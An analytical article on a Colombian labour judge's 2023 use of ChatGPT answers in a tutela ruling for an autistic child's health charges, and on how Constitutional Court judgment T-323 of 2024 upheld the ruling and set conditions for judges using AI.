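# Colombian courts and generative AI: the ChatGPT tutela ruling, judgment T-323 of 2024 and the judiciary's guidelines

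## The Cartagena ruling of January 2023

On 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla García, a labour judge in Cartagena, ruled that a health insurer had to treat an autistic boy without charging his family. He copied his questions to the chatbot ChatGPT, and its four answers, into his written reasons. The Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) later reviewed the case, and its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) left the ruling in force and set conditions for judges who use artificial intelligence (AI). The Judicature Council (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura), which administers Colombia's judiciary, issued binding guidelines on 16 December 2024, as the Court had ordered.

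### Tutelas, insurers and patient charges

The boy's mother had brought a tutela, a fast, informal court action by which anyone can ask any judge to protect a fundamental right. It is based on article 86 of the constitution, quoted in Otálora Gómez's (2024) study of the ruling. People may file at any time and place, for themselves or through someone acting for them, against an act or omission of a public authority or, in some situations, a private body. But the claimant must have standing, act promptly and normally have no other adequate remedy. A judge who grants a tutela orders the defendant to do something or to stop doing it, and the order takes effect at once, even if the loser appeals to a second judge. Every finished case then goes to the Constitutional Court, which may select it for review and confirm, change or annul the rulings.

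The defendant was an EPS (entidad promotora de salud), a health insurer in Colombia's compulsory health system. Insured patients pay two kinds of charge for care. Copayments (copagos) cover part of the price of a service and help finance the system, while moderating fees (cuotas moderadoras) are meant to discourage needless use. Various rules exempt particular groups of patients, and the Constitutional Court has long also exempted people who cannot afford to pay, so that neither charge keeps them from treatment.

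ChatGPT 3.5, the free version of the American company OpenAI's chatbot, was about two months old in January 2023. It generated answers by predicting likely sequences of words, without searching a legal database. Such a system can present false content, such as an invented statute or precedent, as fact, an error known as a hallucination.

### The family's claim

The Constitutional Court withheld the family's names and called the mother Blanca and her son Emilio. Emilio was four, had been diagnosed with autism spectrum disorder and attended psychology, occupational and speech therapy. On 31 August 2022 Blanca asked the EPS to exempt him from both charges, citing Law 1306 of 2009, a statute on people with mental disabilities, and a 2014 health ministry circular. The EPS asked for documents. She supplied them and, by her account, nothing happened. She also got no answer when she asked for help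 with transport, which she needed because Emilio often refused to walk to his sessions. She was a single mother without steady work.

In her tutela she asked for the exemption, transport and comprehensive treatment (tratamiento integral). An order for comprehensive treatment requires complete and continuous care, so the patient does not have to file a new lawsuit for each service.

The insurer defended the charges by arguing that autism is not in itself a mental or intellectual disability, so the boy fell outside the group that the law and the circular exempt. It conceded that autism can occur with learning disabilities, and that a team of specialists might certify one after assessing his IQ, his capacity to learn and his response to therapy. On transport, it replied that the clinic ran its own service and had a place for him, and that no doctor had ordered transport. It opposed an order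 for comprehensive treatment, which it said would rest on future and uncertain facts.

A municipal judge decided the case on 7 December 2022 and granted most of Blanca's requests. The judge ordered the EPS to provide or pay for transport to the therapies for the boy and a companion. The EPS also had to waive both charges on care for his autism for as long as his parents could not afford them, because Blanca had stated that she could not pay and the EPS had produced nothing to rebut her. The judge refused comprehensive treatment after finding no doctor's order for it in the file. The EPS appealed, repeating its earlier arguments, and the appeal went to Padilla.

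### The ruling in order

The Juzgado 1º Laboral del Circuito de Cartagena's *Sentencia No. 032* (2023) has seven pages and eleven numbered sections. It is dated 30 January, but Padilla signed it electronically on the afternoon of the 31st, which is why some reports give the later date. The first seven sections cover the requests, the facts, the insurer's answer, the first ruling, the appeal, the questions to decide and, in a table, whether a tutela was the right action.

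In section 8, Padilla stated that he would confirm the first ruling because the EPS had not shown that the mother could afford the charges. Section 9 lists constitutional provisions (the preamble and articles 1 to 4, 48 to 50 and 86) without explaining how they apply to the case.

Section 10 is more substantial. Padilla had found a close precedent, the Constitutional Court's judgment T-674 of 2016, in which another mother sued the same insurer over transport and charges for a son whose diagnoses included autism. The Court ordered the insurer to provide the transport and waive the charges. Padilla quoted the key passage, under which the charges are lawful, but if a patient cannot pay them, the tutela judge should try to verify the family's hardship and then order the exemption.

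In section 11, Padilla applied this to the boy. He took the diagnosis and the need for therapy as proven from the file. On money, he cited article 167 of the General Code of Procedure, under which a party need not prove an indefinite negative such as "I have no means", and found that the EPS had not rebutted Blanca's statement. This fell slightly short of his own precedent, because he recorded no check of her circumstances. Blanca had said that she was classified as moderately poor in Sisbén, the state's register of households by poverty. When the Corte Constitucional looked her up in March 2024, it found her in the extreme poverty group, so Padilla's finding was sound.

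Padilla had already decided the appeal without answering the insurer's point about classification. He did not need to answer it, because a family that cannot pay is exempt from the charges whatever the diagnosis.

### Four questions to ChatGPT

Later in section 11, Padilla announced that he would "extend the arguments" of the decision by using AI. He had put four questions to ChatGPT, and he set out each one with its answer.

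The judge first asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor is exempt from moderating fees for therapy. The answer was yes. According to ChatGPT, Law 1753 of 2015 exempts minors diagnosed with autism at every public or private provider that receives money from the health system. He then asked whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases. The answer was that a judge would probably grant one if the fees were shown to harm the child's right to health, but that the outcome depends on the facts of each case. The third question was whether the fee is a barrier to care. According to ChatGPT, it can be in some cases, especially for families with little or unstable income, and the rules exempted autistic minors for this reason. Finally, he asked whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. The answer was that it had, and that its decisions bind all authorities, but the answer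 did not include the name of any case.

All four exchanges concern moderating fees, and none covers copayments or transport, which the first judge had also dealt with. Padilla had exempted the boy because his family was poor, whereas the chatbot's first answer relied on a legal exemption for every autistic child. If that had been right, it would have resolved the argument he had left unanswered. The borrowed text therefore added to the ruling's reasons on the one point of law the parties disputed.

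Padilla briefly justified using ChatGPT by citing Law 2213 of 2022, which he wrote was meant to bring information and communication technologies into court proceedings. He described its use as an initiative to speed up tutelas and denied that the answers in any way replaced the judge's decision. He said the aim was to save time in drafting, "after corroborating" the information. He did not say what information he had corroborated or what he had checked it against.

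### The wrong law

That omission matters because the first answer cites Law 1753 of 2015, which is a real statute but not one that supports the answer. It is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018, and the Corte Constitucional found that it does not regulate the exemption. This kind of hallucination is harder to spot than an invented law, because a judge who looks up the number will find a real Colombian statute from the right period and has to read it to discover that the rule is not there. Padilla also left an obvious error in the answer, the non-word "beneficuento" instead of "beneficio" (benefit).

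Which law should the answer have named? The Court gave two lists in the same judgment, and they have no item in common.

| Place in T-323 | Norm | Bearing on the charges |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 364, correcting ChatGPT | Agreement 260 of 2004 | Defines both charges, the services they apply to and the general exceptions |
| Paragraph 364 | Resolution 6468 of 2016 | Health ministry rules on the benefits plan, with further exceptions |
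| Paragraph 364 | Circular 016 of 2014 | Exempts people with a mental disability unless they have the means to pay |
| Paragraphs 387 to 391, deciding the boy's case | Law 1438 of 2011, articles 18 and 66 | Makes certain services free for poor children with a certified disability; orders comprehensive care for people with disabilities |
| Paragraphs 387 to 391 | Law 1618 of 2013, article 9 | Gives people with disabilities functional rehabilitation without either charge |
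| Paragraphs 387 to 391 | Decree 1652 of 2022 | Repeats the exemptions for poor children with disabilities and for rehabilitation |

The lists do not contradict each other, because earlier in the judgment the Court described the 2004 agreement as the general regime and the 2022 decree as an addition to its exceptions. But a reader looking for the rule that exempts this child from the charges would find one answer in paragraph 364 and another in paragraph 387, and the passage that corrects the chatbot omits the statutes that decided his case. The field is confusing even for the country's highest constitutional judges, which partly excuses a wrong citation but is also a good reason not to take citations from a general chatbot.

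ChatGPT got the number of the law wrong, and its unqualified yes also overstated the exemption. None of the norms in the table exempts a child simply for having an autism diagnosis. They require a disability, and several also depend on a certificate, the household's poverty or the kind of service. The Court concluded that this boy qualified, so ChatGPT's answer was right in his case, but under Law 1438 the Court had to rely on both his poverty and his diagnosis.

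### The dispute of February 2023

The ruling became national news within hours and soon reached the foreign press. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá who works on AI regulation, became its best-known critic, first on Twitter and then at length in *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). He objected that Padilla had treated ChatGPT as an oracle, a source of knowledge that needs no verification. He did not oppose courts using new technology, and he credited Padilla with disclosing the tool and marking the text it produced.

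Gutiérrez argued that ChatGPT's answers were "not incidental but determinant". By his estimate, the chatbot's text made up about 29% of the ruling (two of seven pages), and the questions concerned the central legal issues in the case. This overstates the answers' effect on the outcome. The precedent and the finding on the family's means support the same order without the four answers, and the Constitutional Court later took the same view. Gutiérrez has a better case about the ruling's reasons, since Padilla explicitly wrote that he was adding the chatbot's text to the grounds of the decision.

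His second argument was about checking, and the evidence supports him. He found no sign in the ruling that Padilla or a clerk had compared the answers with any other source. When he put the same four questions to ChatGPT himself, he got slightly different answers. He then asked for Constitutional Court cases to support them, and the chatbot invented the facts and reasoning of one ruling and cited another that did not exist. El Colombiano's *Judge of Cartagena used the artificial intelligence of ChatGPT to define sentence* (2023) also reported the test, but said the second case dealt with another subject. No invented precedent entered Padilla's ruling because he had not asked for case names, though that would have been an obvious follow-up question.

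Padilla defended himself on the radio and in the newspapers. He told Blu Radio that judges are not fools and do not stop being "thinking beings" because they put questions to an application, La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* reported. In another radio interview, he argued that a clerk could have supplied the same text. The comparison is fair for drafting but works less well for sources, because a judge can ask a clerk where a rule comes from and expect to see the page. CBS News' *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling on child's medical rights case* reported that he suspected many colleagues would also begin to construct their rulings "ethically" with AI. ChatGPT itself was incidental to him, and he said that in three months it could be some other tool, according to Africanews' *Unusual a Colombian judge consults ChatGPT to rule* (2023).

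Padilla gave his fullest reply in an interview, El Universal's *The judge who connected the country's justice with artificial intelligence speaks* (2023). He argued that most of what judges decide every day is repetitive and that these cases clog the courts, so faster drafting means more timely justice. Gutiérrez answered that a judge who has to verify everything an unreliable tool produces loses the time it saved. Neither man offered figures. Padilla already had his precedent and his finding before he opened the chatbot, so it is hard to see what drafting time the four answers could have saved in this case.

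Padilla and Gutiérrez also disagreed about the law. Padilla told El Universal that Law 2213 was a "binding and imperative mandate" to use technology. Its wording is weaker: under article 2, courts "may" use information technology in handling cases when suitable technology is available to them, and Gutiérrez relied on the suitability condition. The law made the pandemic's remote hearings and electronic filings permanent, and it does not mention artificial intelligence. Padilla's reading is at most a possible extension of the law's purpose.

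Asked in the same interview whether AI could change the outcome of a labour case, Padilla said it could, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI only helped with the writing. He said it might find valuable information on the internet that the judge did not know about, and so prevent a mistake. The judge would have to corroborate the information, but Padilla expected that little validation would be necessary in time, as cases repeated themselves. On the radio he had described ChatGPT as picking the best texts from the internet and compiling them. Gutiérrez took this as proof that Padilla did not understand the tool. The description was wrong, because ChatGPT 3.5 generated new text and had no list of sources to pick from.

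Octavio Tejeiro, a judge of Colombia's Supreme Court, said in The Guardian's *Colombian judge says he used ChatGPT in ruling* (2023) that the fear of robot judges amounted to a moral panic. He said the tool would probably soon be commonplace, provided that it never became more important than the person using it. He had not used it himself but would consider it. Otálora Gómez thought that people arguing over whether judges may use ChatGPT had overlooked the simpler question of whether this ruling was well made.

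Ten days after Padilla's ruling, María Victoria Quiñones, a magistrate of the Administrative Tribunal of Magdalena, also transcribed ChatGPT's answers in a court order. The answers covered what an avatar is and how to verify the identity of people who attend a virtual hearing. She held the hearing in her case in the metaverse, on Meta's Horizon Workrooms, on 15 February. Verfassungsblog treats her questions as less central to the dispute than Padilla's, though still relevant to due process.

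Padilla told those who called his ruling unethical that criticism is easy, and that much of it came from people who had never had to write a judgment. In February 2023 he declined to defend the ruling itself in the press, telling El Universal that judgments are defended in the courts. At a Bogotá conference in August 2024 he still cited statutory provisions in favour of court technology, but now accepted that judges would have to discard some uses of AI (Bravo Colina, 2024, *El uso de las herramientas de IA en procesos judiciales*).

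## How the Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling

### Selection and evidence

On 28 April 2023, a selection chamber of the Constitutional Court initially declined to take the case for review. Two magistrates of the Court and the Ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo), the state's human rights office, then filed requests known as insistences, which ask the Court to reconsider. Magistrate Paola Andrea Meneses Mosquera argued that no rules governed AI in judicial reasoning and that the Court would have to set some. Magistrate José Fernando Reyes Cuartas also wanted the Court to decide the terms on which judges could use ChatGPT. H13N's *La Corte Constitucional evaluaría la implementación de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the Ombudsman had asked for the use of AI in court rulings. According to the Court, the Ombudsman accepted that technology could help judges but saw a possible breach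 of due process, and asked for limits and controls.

Another selection chamber took the case that June because it was novel and the Court needed to clarify the scope of a fundamental right. The case went to the Second Review Chamber, made up of Diana Fajardo Rivera, Vladimir Fernández Andrade and Juan Carlos Cortés González, who presided and wrote the judgment. All three signed it on 2 August 2024, eighteen months after Padilla's ruling.

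Cortés González began collecting evidence on 22 August 2023. He called Padilla to testify and asked Blanca about her son's care. He also asked public bodies, judges' associations, lawyers, civil society groups, engineering faculties and OpenAI about existing protocols, the technical limits of generative AI and its effect on judicial reasoning. In December the chamber suspended the deadline for three months and asked for more evidence, including on the technical and financial requirements for bringing such tools into the courts. More than twenty people and institutions answered, including OpenAI and Juan David Gutiérrez, a critic of Padilla. The engineering faculty of the Universidad de los Andes said the matter was outside its remit.

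The Court also received submissions it had not requested. Link TIC, a technology company, argued that ChatGPT could make courts faster and more precise, as long as its use was regulated and monitored and it did not replace human judgment. Daniel Cortés, a citizen who joined the case on the mother's side, thought judges lacked the training to use it. He asked the Court to keep the order in the boy's favour but strike out the passage based on ChatGPT, because the answers contained errors about the law and precedent.

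The digital rights group Fundación Karisma and the free speech group El Veinte filed a joint submission (Karisma and El Veinte, 2024) that treated the ruling as part of a broader trend towards digital justice. The Court quoted their warning that a system trained on material from around the world might favour American or European lines of case law because more of that material exists. A judge would struggle to notice this, since the user cannot trace an answer to its sources.

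### Padilla's testimony

Padilla said under oath that he had made the decision himself and had consulted ChatGPT afterwards, as one more working tool. He described a "traditional" method, which relied on legal reasoning and searches of case law databases, and a second method that used AI to generate additional text. He compared the chatbot to a library catalogue and called its answers "doctrine without scholars". He said he had printed the questions and answers to show the public where the text came from and that he remained responsible for the decision.

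He also insisted that he had checked the information. In the passages that the Corte Constitucional quoted, the only check he described was that the text agreed with what he "intuitively" recognised as the direction of the Court's case law. That would explain why he missed the wrong statute, since an experienced judge can tell by intuition that an answer fits the case law but has to look up the law to know whether a citation is correct.

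### The Court's ChatGPT session

On 8 March 2024 three members of Cortés González's staff put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5, using separate devices and accounts. One copied his wording exactly. Another began by writing that she was a Colombian labour judge, and the third that she was a law student at a Colombian university. The first of them left out the question about barriers to care by mistake, so the session produced eleven answers to compare with Padilla's four.

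| Question | Padilla, January 2023 | Same wording, March 2024 | As a labour judge | As a law student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic minor exempt from moderating fees? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It varies by country | It may depend on the disability and the family's means | It depends on several factors; check Law 1751 of 2015, among others |
| Should judges grant these tutelas? | Probably, if the fees harm the right to health | It depends on the country's law and the facts | Possibly, if the fees obstruct therapy | It depends on the law, the evidence and the facts |
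| Is the fee a barrier to care? | In some cases | Not asked | Not in principle, but it can be if the burden is excessive | It could be |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably? | Yes, with no case named | No access to case law; courts in many countries have | Yes, with no case named | It has ruled on disability rights, perhaps including fees |

None of the new answers mentioned Law 1753, the law in Padilla's ruling, or repeated the unqualified yes to the first question. But the student's answer mentioned a law with a number two lower, Law 1751 of 2015, the statute on the right to health.

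The Court concluded that the answers had changed in little more than a year and that they depended on the context the user gave. The table clearly shows the change. The effect of context is likely, since both users who mentioned Colombia got answers about Colombian law and the one who did not got general remarks. But Padilla had recorded no such context either, and his answers were about Colombia. The annex records that the student had told ChatGPT she was researching copayments and children with disabilities, which the main text of the judgment omits. The staff asked each question once per version, so their test cannot separate the effect of the wording from chance or from changes to the model. This matters little for the Court's purpose, because answers that change for any of these reasons are a poor authority for a legal rule.

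At the end of the exercise, the staff asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. ChatGPT answered that it could not, but that it could help correct the grammar and style of a draft. The Court inferred that the tool "knows its limitations". This was a weaker part of the exercise, because ChatGPT generates statements about itself in the same way as statements about Colombian health law, which the Court had just shown to be unreliable.

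### Who decided, and for what reasons?

The chamber took up the ChatGPT issue on its own initiative, as the Court may do whenever a tutela file suggests a breach of due process. Under the Court's earlier case law, a breach must be evident, proven and significant, and must substantially affect the decision. The chamber questioned whether Padilla or an AI had decided the case, and whether the decision rested on proper reasons or on hallucinations.

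The first doubt concerns the natural judge, the due-process guarantee that a case is decided by a competent, independent and impartial judge designated in advance by law. It comes from article 29 of the constitution and from treaties such as the American Convention on Human Rights. None of these texts expressly requires the judge to be human, but the Court inferred this from the rules on who may hold judicial office. Under the constitution, for example, a high court magistrate must be a Colombian by birth, a citizen and a lawyer. Law 270 of 1996, the statute on the administration of justice, sets similar requirements for other judges, including conduct in keeping with the dignity of the office. No statute gives a machine the power to judge. A decision made by an AI without a judge's own assessment is therefore invalid, however simple the case.

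This is a convincing reading of current law. The Court also predicted that a machine judge would raise "irresolvable" problems of constitutional principle, but it did not explain what they were. Rules written for human candidates cannot determine what a future legislature might do.

The Court then extended the guarantee to rulings signed by a human judge. It held that a judge violates the guarantee by using AI to replace the human reasoning needed to interpret the facts and evidence, give reasons for the ruling or decide the case. Without this extension, a judge could satisfy the guarantee by signing whatever a chatbot produced.

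Using AI could also compromise a judge's independence and impartiality, because a tool trained on biased data may push the judge towards one side without anyone noticing. The Court gave an AI as an example of an outside power that must not influence how a judge considers a case. Taken literally, that would rule out far more uses of AI than the Court went on to prohibit. When it reviewed Padilla's ruling, the Court did not examine the four answers for bias.

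The second doubt was about the ruling's reasons. Under Colombian case law, a judgment can fail for lack of reasoning if it gives no reasons or if its reasons are contradictory, incomplete or false. Reasoning is false when it openly departs from the proven truth by inventing, suppressing or distorting evidence that would lead to a different legal conclusion. According to the Corte Constitucional, a hallucination that the judge fails to notice can have the same effect and make the decision invalid. The Court gave the example of Mata v. Avianca, a New York case in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT and filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. The judge sanctioned him and his firm.

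In the same passage, the Court said that about 62% of information on the internet is unreliable, but it cited only the home page of Ireland's statistics office, where a reader cannot find the figure.

Padilla had overlooked this kind of error when he copied the reference to Law 1753. The Court never expressly called his reasoning false. It wrote that he had risked including untrue information and that the data were "not entirely precise". The definition suggests a better explanation of why the error did not make his reasoning false. False reasoning has to lead to a different legal conclusion, and removing the wrong statute from this ruling would not change the order.

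### A valid ruling and an improper use

The Court found no violation of due process because, in his ruling, Padilla first applied his own legal grounds to the boy's case and "only then" turned to ChatGPT. He had therefore interpreted the facts, weighed the evidence and decided the case himself. The Court held that the ruling was completely valid and praised his conduct as innovative and loyal.

The Court nevertheless called the judge's use of ChatGPT improper. Of the three duties it examined, he had fully met only the duty of privacy, since he had not entered medical records or personal data about the boy or the parties.

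The Court held that transparency required more than naming the tool and reproducing the exchange. It called Padilla's account of how he had used ChatGPT "only partial", because the Court's own session with the chatbot had shown how much the answers depend on context. This standard is demanding, since Padilla had printed every question and answer. The criticism is also unclear, because a few paragraphs later the Court wrote that he seemed to have given the chatbot no context. If so, he had none to disclose, and the problem was how he asked the questions.

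The finding on responsibility is easier to follow, because Padilla had included a wrong citation and had asked a tool with no specialist knowledge of Colombian law how to resolve cases like this one. The Court added that judges owe the public clear decisions without superfluous arguments. It penalized neither breach. In January 2023, neither the Court nor the Judicature Council had told judges what these duties required of them when they used a chatbot.

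### Did Padilla decide first?

The Court relied on the layout of Padilla's ruling and on his own account to conclude that he decided first. Both are weak evidence. A judge who had started with ChatGPT could have written the same eleven sections in the same order, and Padilla testified nearly seven months after the ruling at the earliest, when he had a strong interest in saying he had decided first. In his favour, the ruling itself introduced ChatGPT's answers as an extension of "the decision adopted". La Página also reported that he said on the radio within days of the ruling that judges could rely on such tools without being replaced by them. A chat history or a dated draft would have been better evidence of the sequence, but the Court cited neither.

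A stronger argument for the ruling, which does not depend on timing, is that Padilla's other grounds support the order without ChatGPT's answers. The Constitutional Court also upheld the exemption under statutes that do not appear in those answers.

This deals with the doubt about reasons, but not necessarily with the doubt about who decided, because under the Court's own rule a decision taken by an AI is invalid even if it is correct. On that second doubt, the content of the exchange helps Padilla. ChatGPT's four answers contain no precedent, no mention of the burden of proof and no facts about this family, so he must have found those grounds elsewhere, whether he opened ChatGPT before or after. The Court was therefore right to let the decision stand, although the order of the paragraphs was not the best reason to do so.

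Gutiérrez's objection that the answers were "determinant" still holds in a narrower form. The Court acknowledged that Padilla had made the chatbot's text part of the grounds of his judgment, but its own rule forbids using AI to replace a judge's reasoning when the judge gives reasons. Padilla's use of the text is compatible with that rule only if adding to a judge's reasons differs from replacing them. That distinction works for the family's lack of money, on which Padilla had his own argument, but less well for the insurer's point about disability, which only the chatbot's text addressed.

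Daniel Cortés proposed removing the generated passage and keeping the order, which would have dealt with this directly. The Court did not discuss his proposal when it assessed the ruling, and the passage stayed in.

Whether a judge reached a decision before consulting a chatbot is also a poor test for future cases, because a judge who consulted it first can put its contribution last in the ruling or leave it out. The Court noted that such use had come to light only when judges declared it, as Padilla did, and that there might be more cases than anyone knew of.

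### The orders for the child

The insurer argued that the case was moot because it had already granted the exemption and was providing transport. Blanca agreed that it had responded diligently, but she said clinics often still asked her to pay because nobody had told them about the exemption, and she had to go back to the insurer each time to sort it out. She also said the transport covered the boy's therapies but not his visits to the neurologist, psychiatrist and geneticist, or tests such as scans and electrocardiograms.

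The Corte Constitucional confirmed Padilla's ruling only in part, to close these gaps. It gave the EPS 48 hours to do everything needed for clinics to apply the exemption without involving the mother. Within the same period, the EPS had to provide or pay for transport for the boy and a companion to any medical care or test for his autism, for as long as his parents could not afford it. The Court's reasons refer to transport between municipalities, but the order is for urban transport from his home in Cartagena.

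Like both lower courts, the Constitutional Court refused to order comprehensive treatment. Nothing in the file showed that the EPS had rejected a doctor's order, and Blanca had told the Court that her son was receiving all the care his doctors prescribed.

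## The conditions that T-323 sets for judges

The Corte Constitucional let Padilla's ruling stand but set conditions for later judges who use such tools. It thought banning AI from the courts would be naive, but it also rejected "free and intuitive" use. Its conditions are spread over about two hundred paragraphs and are not always consistent.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

The main prohibition is the non-substitution of human reasoning: AI may not interpret facts, assess evidence, give the reasons for a decision or take it. In paragraphs 221 to 223, the Court listed three kinds of work that AI may do:

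- administrative and document work, such as assigning cases, scheduling hearings, digitising and sorting files, and searching case law
- support for judicial work, such as tracking lines of precedent, analysing statistics, spotting repetitive issues and answering the public's questions from a fixed bank of replies
- correcting and summarising texts.

Under T-323, AI must not create content, interpret facts or evidence, or decide cases, and a member of the judicial staff must check its work afterwards.

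The Court's example of permitted support is Pretoria, its own system for sorting and searching the more than 3,400 tutelas it receives every day. Before anyone reads a ruling, Pretoria can show where the case came from, which right the claimant invoked, what the judge decided and whether the case involves a specially protected person. Staff can search for phrases, filter cases by category and produce charts and heat maps. Pretoria does not select or rank cases, and interns and judicial assistants still analyse each tutela and record its main features on a form.

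Pretoria is an easy case because it sorts existing rulings and, as the Court pointed out, does not use ChatGPT or anything similar. But labeling someone as specially protected involves some interpretation of the facts, so the individual human analysis is an important safeguard.

Generative AI is harder to fit into the list. A chatbot's summary is new text, so a literal ban on creating content would cancel the permission to summarise. In paragraph 241, the Court accepted that AI might help judges with an initial search and analysis of information, and later with drafting and language. It restated the permitted uses in paragraph 296 without mentioning the ban on creating content. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura also left the ban out of the list of permitted uses in its plain-language guide to the judgment, which it sent to judicial staff across the country in September 2024 with *Circular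 PCSJC24-37* (2024). The most workable reading is that "content" means the substance of a ruling, so a chatbot may reword a judge's argument but not supply one.

Esteban David Guzmán Lara, a law student at the Universidad Libre in Cartagena, wrote in a commentary on T-323 that AI may even help to write drafts. That goes too far if the draft includes the reasons for the decision. But he rightly objected that the Court did not define when support becomes decisive influence. For example, a search tool that finds five precedents and misses a sixth may change the outcome of a case even if the judge writes the whole ruling.

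He also thought the Court's rules seemed stricter than the European Union's. The EU's AI Act allows systems that help judges interpret facts and law, but classes them as high-risk and subjects them to extra duties. Both sets of rules leave the final decision to a human, but the Colombian rules are stricter about what a judge may ask a general chatbot.

### Descriptive and normative questions

In paragraph 369, the Corte Constitucional addressed AI tools that are not specialised in Colombian law and that nobody has expressly authorised for judicial work. It said such tools should provide only descriptive information, and that normative questions, about how to decide a case, are "not admissible". Its two examples of descriptive questions were what autism spectrum disorder is and which sources a judge should consult on Colombian case law about autistic children's right to health. The Court considered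 even these answers risky, so a judge who asks for them takes on the duties of transparency, responsibility and privacy.

A judge deciding whether an insurer must pay for a child's transport could ask a chatbot, "Which Constitutional Court judgments deal with transport to therapy?" This is allowed as a request for sources, much like the Court's second example. The judge must disclose the use. The judge must also find each judgment in an official database and read it, because ChatGPT invented a ruling when Gutiérrez asked it for precedents in 2023.

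The judge could instead ask, "The mother cannot pay and no doctor has ordered transport. Should I order the insurer to provide it?" T-323 does not allow this, even if the judge intends to check the answer, because the judge is asking for a decision.

Many useful questions fall between these two. Padilla's first question was whether an autistic minor is exempt from moderating fees. It looks descriptive because it asks what the law provides, but the answer would settle the point the insurer disputed. The Court did not classify his questions individually. It wrote that they were aimed at a possible resolution of the case, which suggests that a judge should be wary of asking a chatbot about a disputed point of law. It would be safer to ask where to find the rule and then read it.

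The Court encouraged the judiciary to develop its own AI platform, designed only for the courts. Paragraph 369 leaves room for an authorised, specialised tool of this kind to answer normative questions. The judge would still have to interpret the facts, give the reasons and decide.

### Transparency, responsibility and privacy

To be transparent, a judge who uses AI must tell the parties. Under paragraph 371, the judge must also explain how he or she learned to use the tool, how it works and what its limits are. The judge's ruling must disclose the data used, show where the AI's results appear and justify the tool as necessary and suitable. The explanation must be understandable, convincing, complete and specific. These requirements are meant to let the parties contest what the AI contributed.

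This is a lot to ask for minor uses. The Court itself translated several foreign documents with DeepL, an AI translation service, and disclosed this in one-sentence footnotes that did not describe the tool's limits or the staff's training. That seems adequate for translating a public report, but it does not meet the requirements of paragraph 371. The Court warned elsewhere that general rules on AI tend to group uses with very different risks, and its own transparency rule does the same.

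Responsibility means, above all, that the judge must verify that the output is real, relevant to the case, consistent with the facts and the law, and understandable. The judge must also have training and, before using a tool, find out who developed it, how it works and what the company does with users' data. ChatGPT is not a person and cannot be a co-author, so the ruling must identify the legal or academic sources behind any text ChatGPT produced. Paragraph 372 also requires the judge to make sure that the system was trained on recent, sufficient and relevant data for Colombia, and to report any inconsistency in the ruling.

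Privacy includes the clearest prohibition in this part of the judgment. According to paragraph 290, Colombian law does not allow anyone to enter semi-private, private or reserved case data into an AI that a private party owns. The Court took these categories from its earlier case law:

| Category | Examples | May a judge enter it into a privately owned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Final court rulings, civil status | Paragraph 290 does not forbid it |
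| Semi-private | Dealings with social security bodies, financial behaviour | No |
| Private | Medical records, merchants' books | No |
| Reserved | Genetic information, sexual orientation, ideology | No |

In a health tutela, this prohibition covers most of the file. A judge may ask ChatGPT to summarise a final, published judgment but not a mother's petition with her child's medical records attached. The prohibition also affects clerical tasks, such as the Court's example of asking an AI how many witnesses testified, who they were and when they gave evidence. The AI needs the evidence to answer, and a judge who gives that evidence to a private company may face disciplinary or criminal liability.

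The Court was less strict in paragraph 373, where it required judges to assess the risks of giving personal data to an AI system and to prevent leaks, especially with outside tools. The Judicature Council used this milder version to explain the duty of privacy in its guide. A judge who read only that explanation could conclude that a careful risk assessment is enough. Paragraph 373 is compatible with the prohibition in paragraph 290 if the assessment applies to systems that the judiciary owns and the prohibition to all others. If a commercial provider promised by contract not to reuse the data, much of the Court's reason for the prohibition would disappear, but the prohibition would still apply because it depends on who owns the system.

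### The twelve principles

In its fourth order, the Court listed twelve principles. The first four are transparency, responsibility, privacy and the non-substitution of human reasoning. Paragraph 423 defines the other eight:

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Seriousness and verification | Staff examine the tool's sources, limits, faults and risks for the case at hand |
| Risk prevention | Staff apply controls against errors, outdated information, hallucinations and bias |
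| Equality and equity | Staff eliminate discrimination that results from biased tools |
| Human control | People can scrutinise decisions that involved AI and appeal to human authorities |
| Ethical regulation | Judges and staff develop standards for their own conduct |
| Adherence to good practices and collective standards | Staff follow the rules that the judiciary's administrators and courts adopt |
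| Continuous monitoring and adaptation | Staff adjust their use as law, society and technology change |
| Suitability | The technology makes access to justice easier and faster |

In T-323, human control concerns what happens after a decision, when a person affected by it needs enough information to question it and a human authority to hear the appeal. In other discussions of AI, the term often means that a person supervises the system while it works.

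Suitability repeats the aim of Law 2213, which Padilla had cited to justify using ChatGPT. A tool that slows a case down is hard to justify under it, even if the judge discloses the tool and checks every answer. Several of the other principles overlap. Verification, for example, is both a separate principle and part of responsibility, so a judge who fails to check a citation breaches both.

### Are the conditions binding?

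In the first paragraph of the fourth order, the Court exhorts judges to consider the proper use of ChatGPT and similar tools and to respect ethical criteria and the constitution. This is weaker than a command, and the Court used the verb "order" when it addressed the Judicature Council in the next two points. Under the second paragraph of the fourth order, however, judicial officials and employees "shall apply" (*aplicarán*) the twelve principles.

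Other passages conflict on whether the principles are binding. The Court called them "guiding criteria" in paragraph 423, but in paragraph 425 it wrote that staff must apply its parameters until the Judicature Council issued guidelines. In paragraph 298, it wrote that judges who use AI breach their legal duties if they delegate reasoning to the tool, conceal its use, fail to check the information rigorously or fail to protect personal data. Reckless use may make the judge liable. The better reading is that the principles bind any judge who uses AI, while the exhortation leaves judges free to decide whether they need AI.

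The binding part of the judgment, the sentence with "shall apply", is easy to miss. *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (Losano, 2026) quotes the Court's official summary of the judgment at length, but the quoted summary covers the exhortation and not that sentence.

A tutela judgment normally binds only the parties, but in paragraph 411 the Corte Constitucional gave T-323 inter comunis effect, which extends a tutela judgment to others in the same situation. The Court explained that there were no official rules on AI in the courts and that judges who used it could violate due process in other cases.

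One paragraph earlier, the Court defined two ways of extending a judgment. Inter comunis effect covers people who will be directly affected by the decision and who form one community with the parties because they share the same facts. Inter pares effect applies when a case raises a legal problem about how to interpret or apply a set of rules. Judges must then follow the Court's solution in similar present or future cases, even if the people involved do not belong to the same community.

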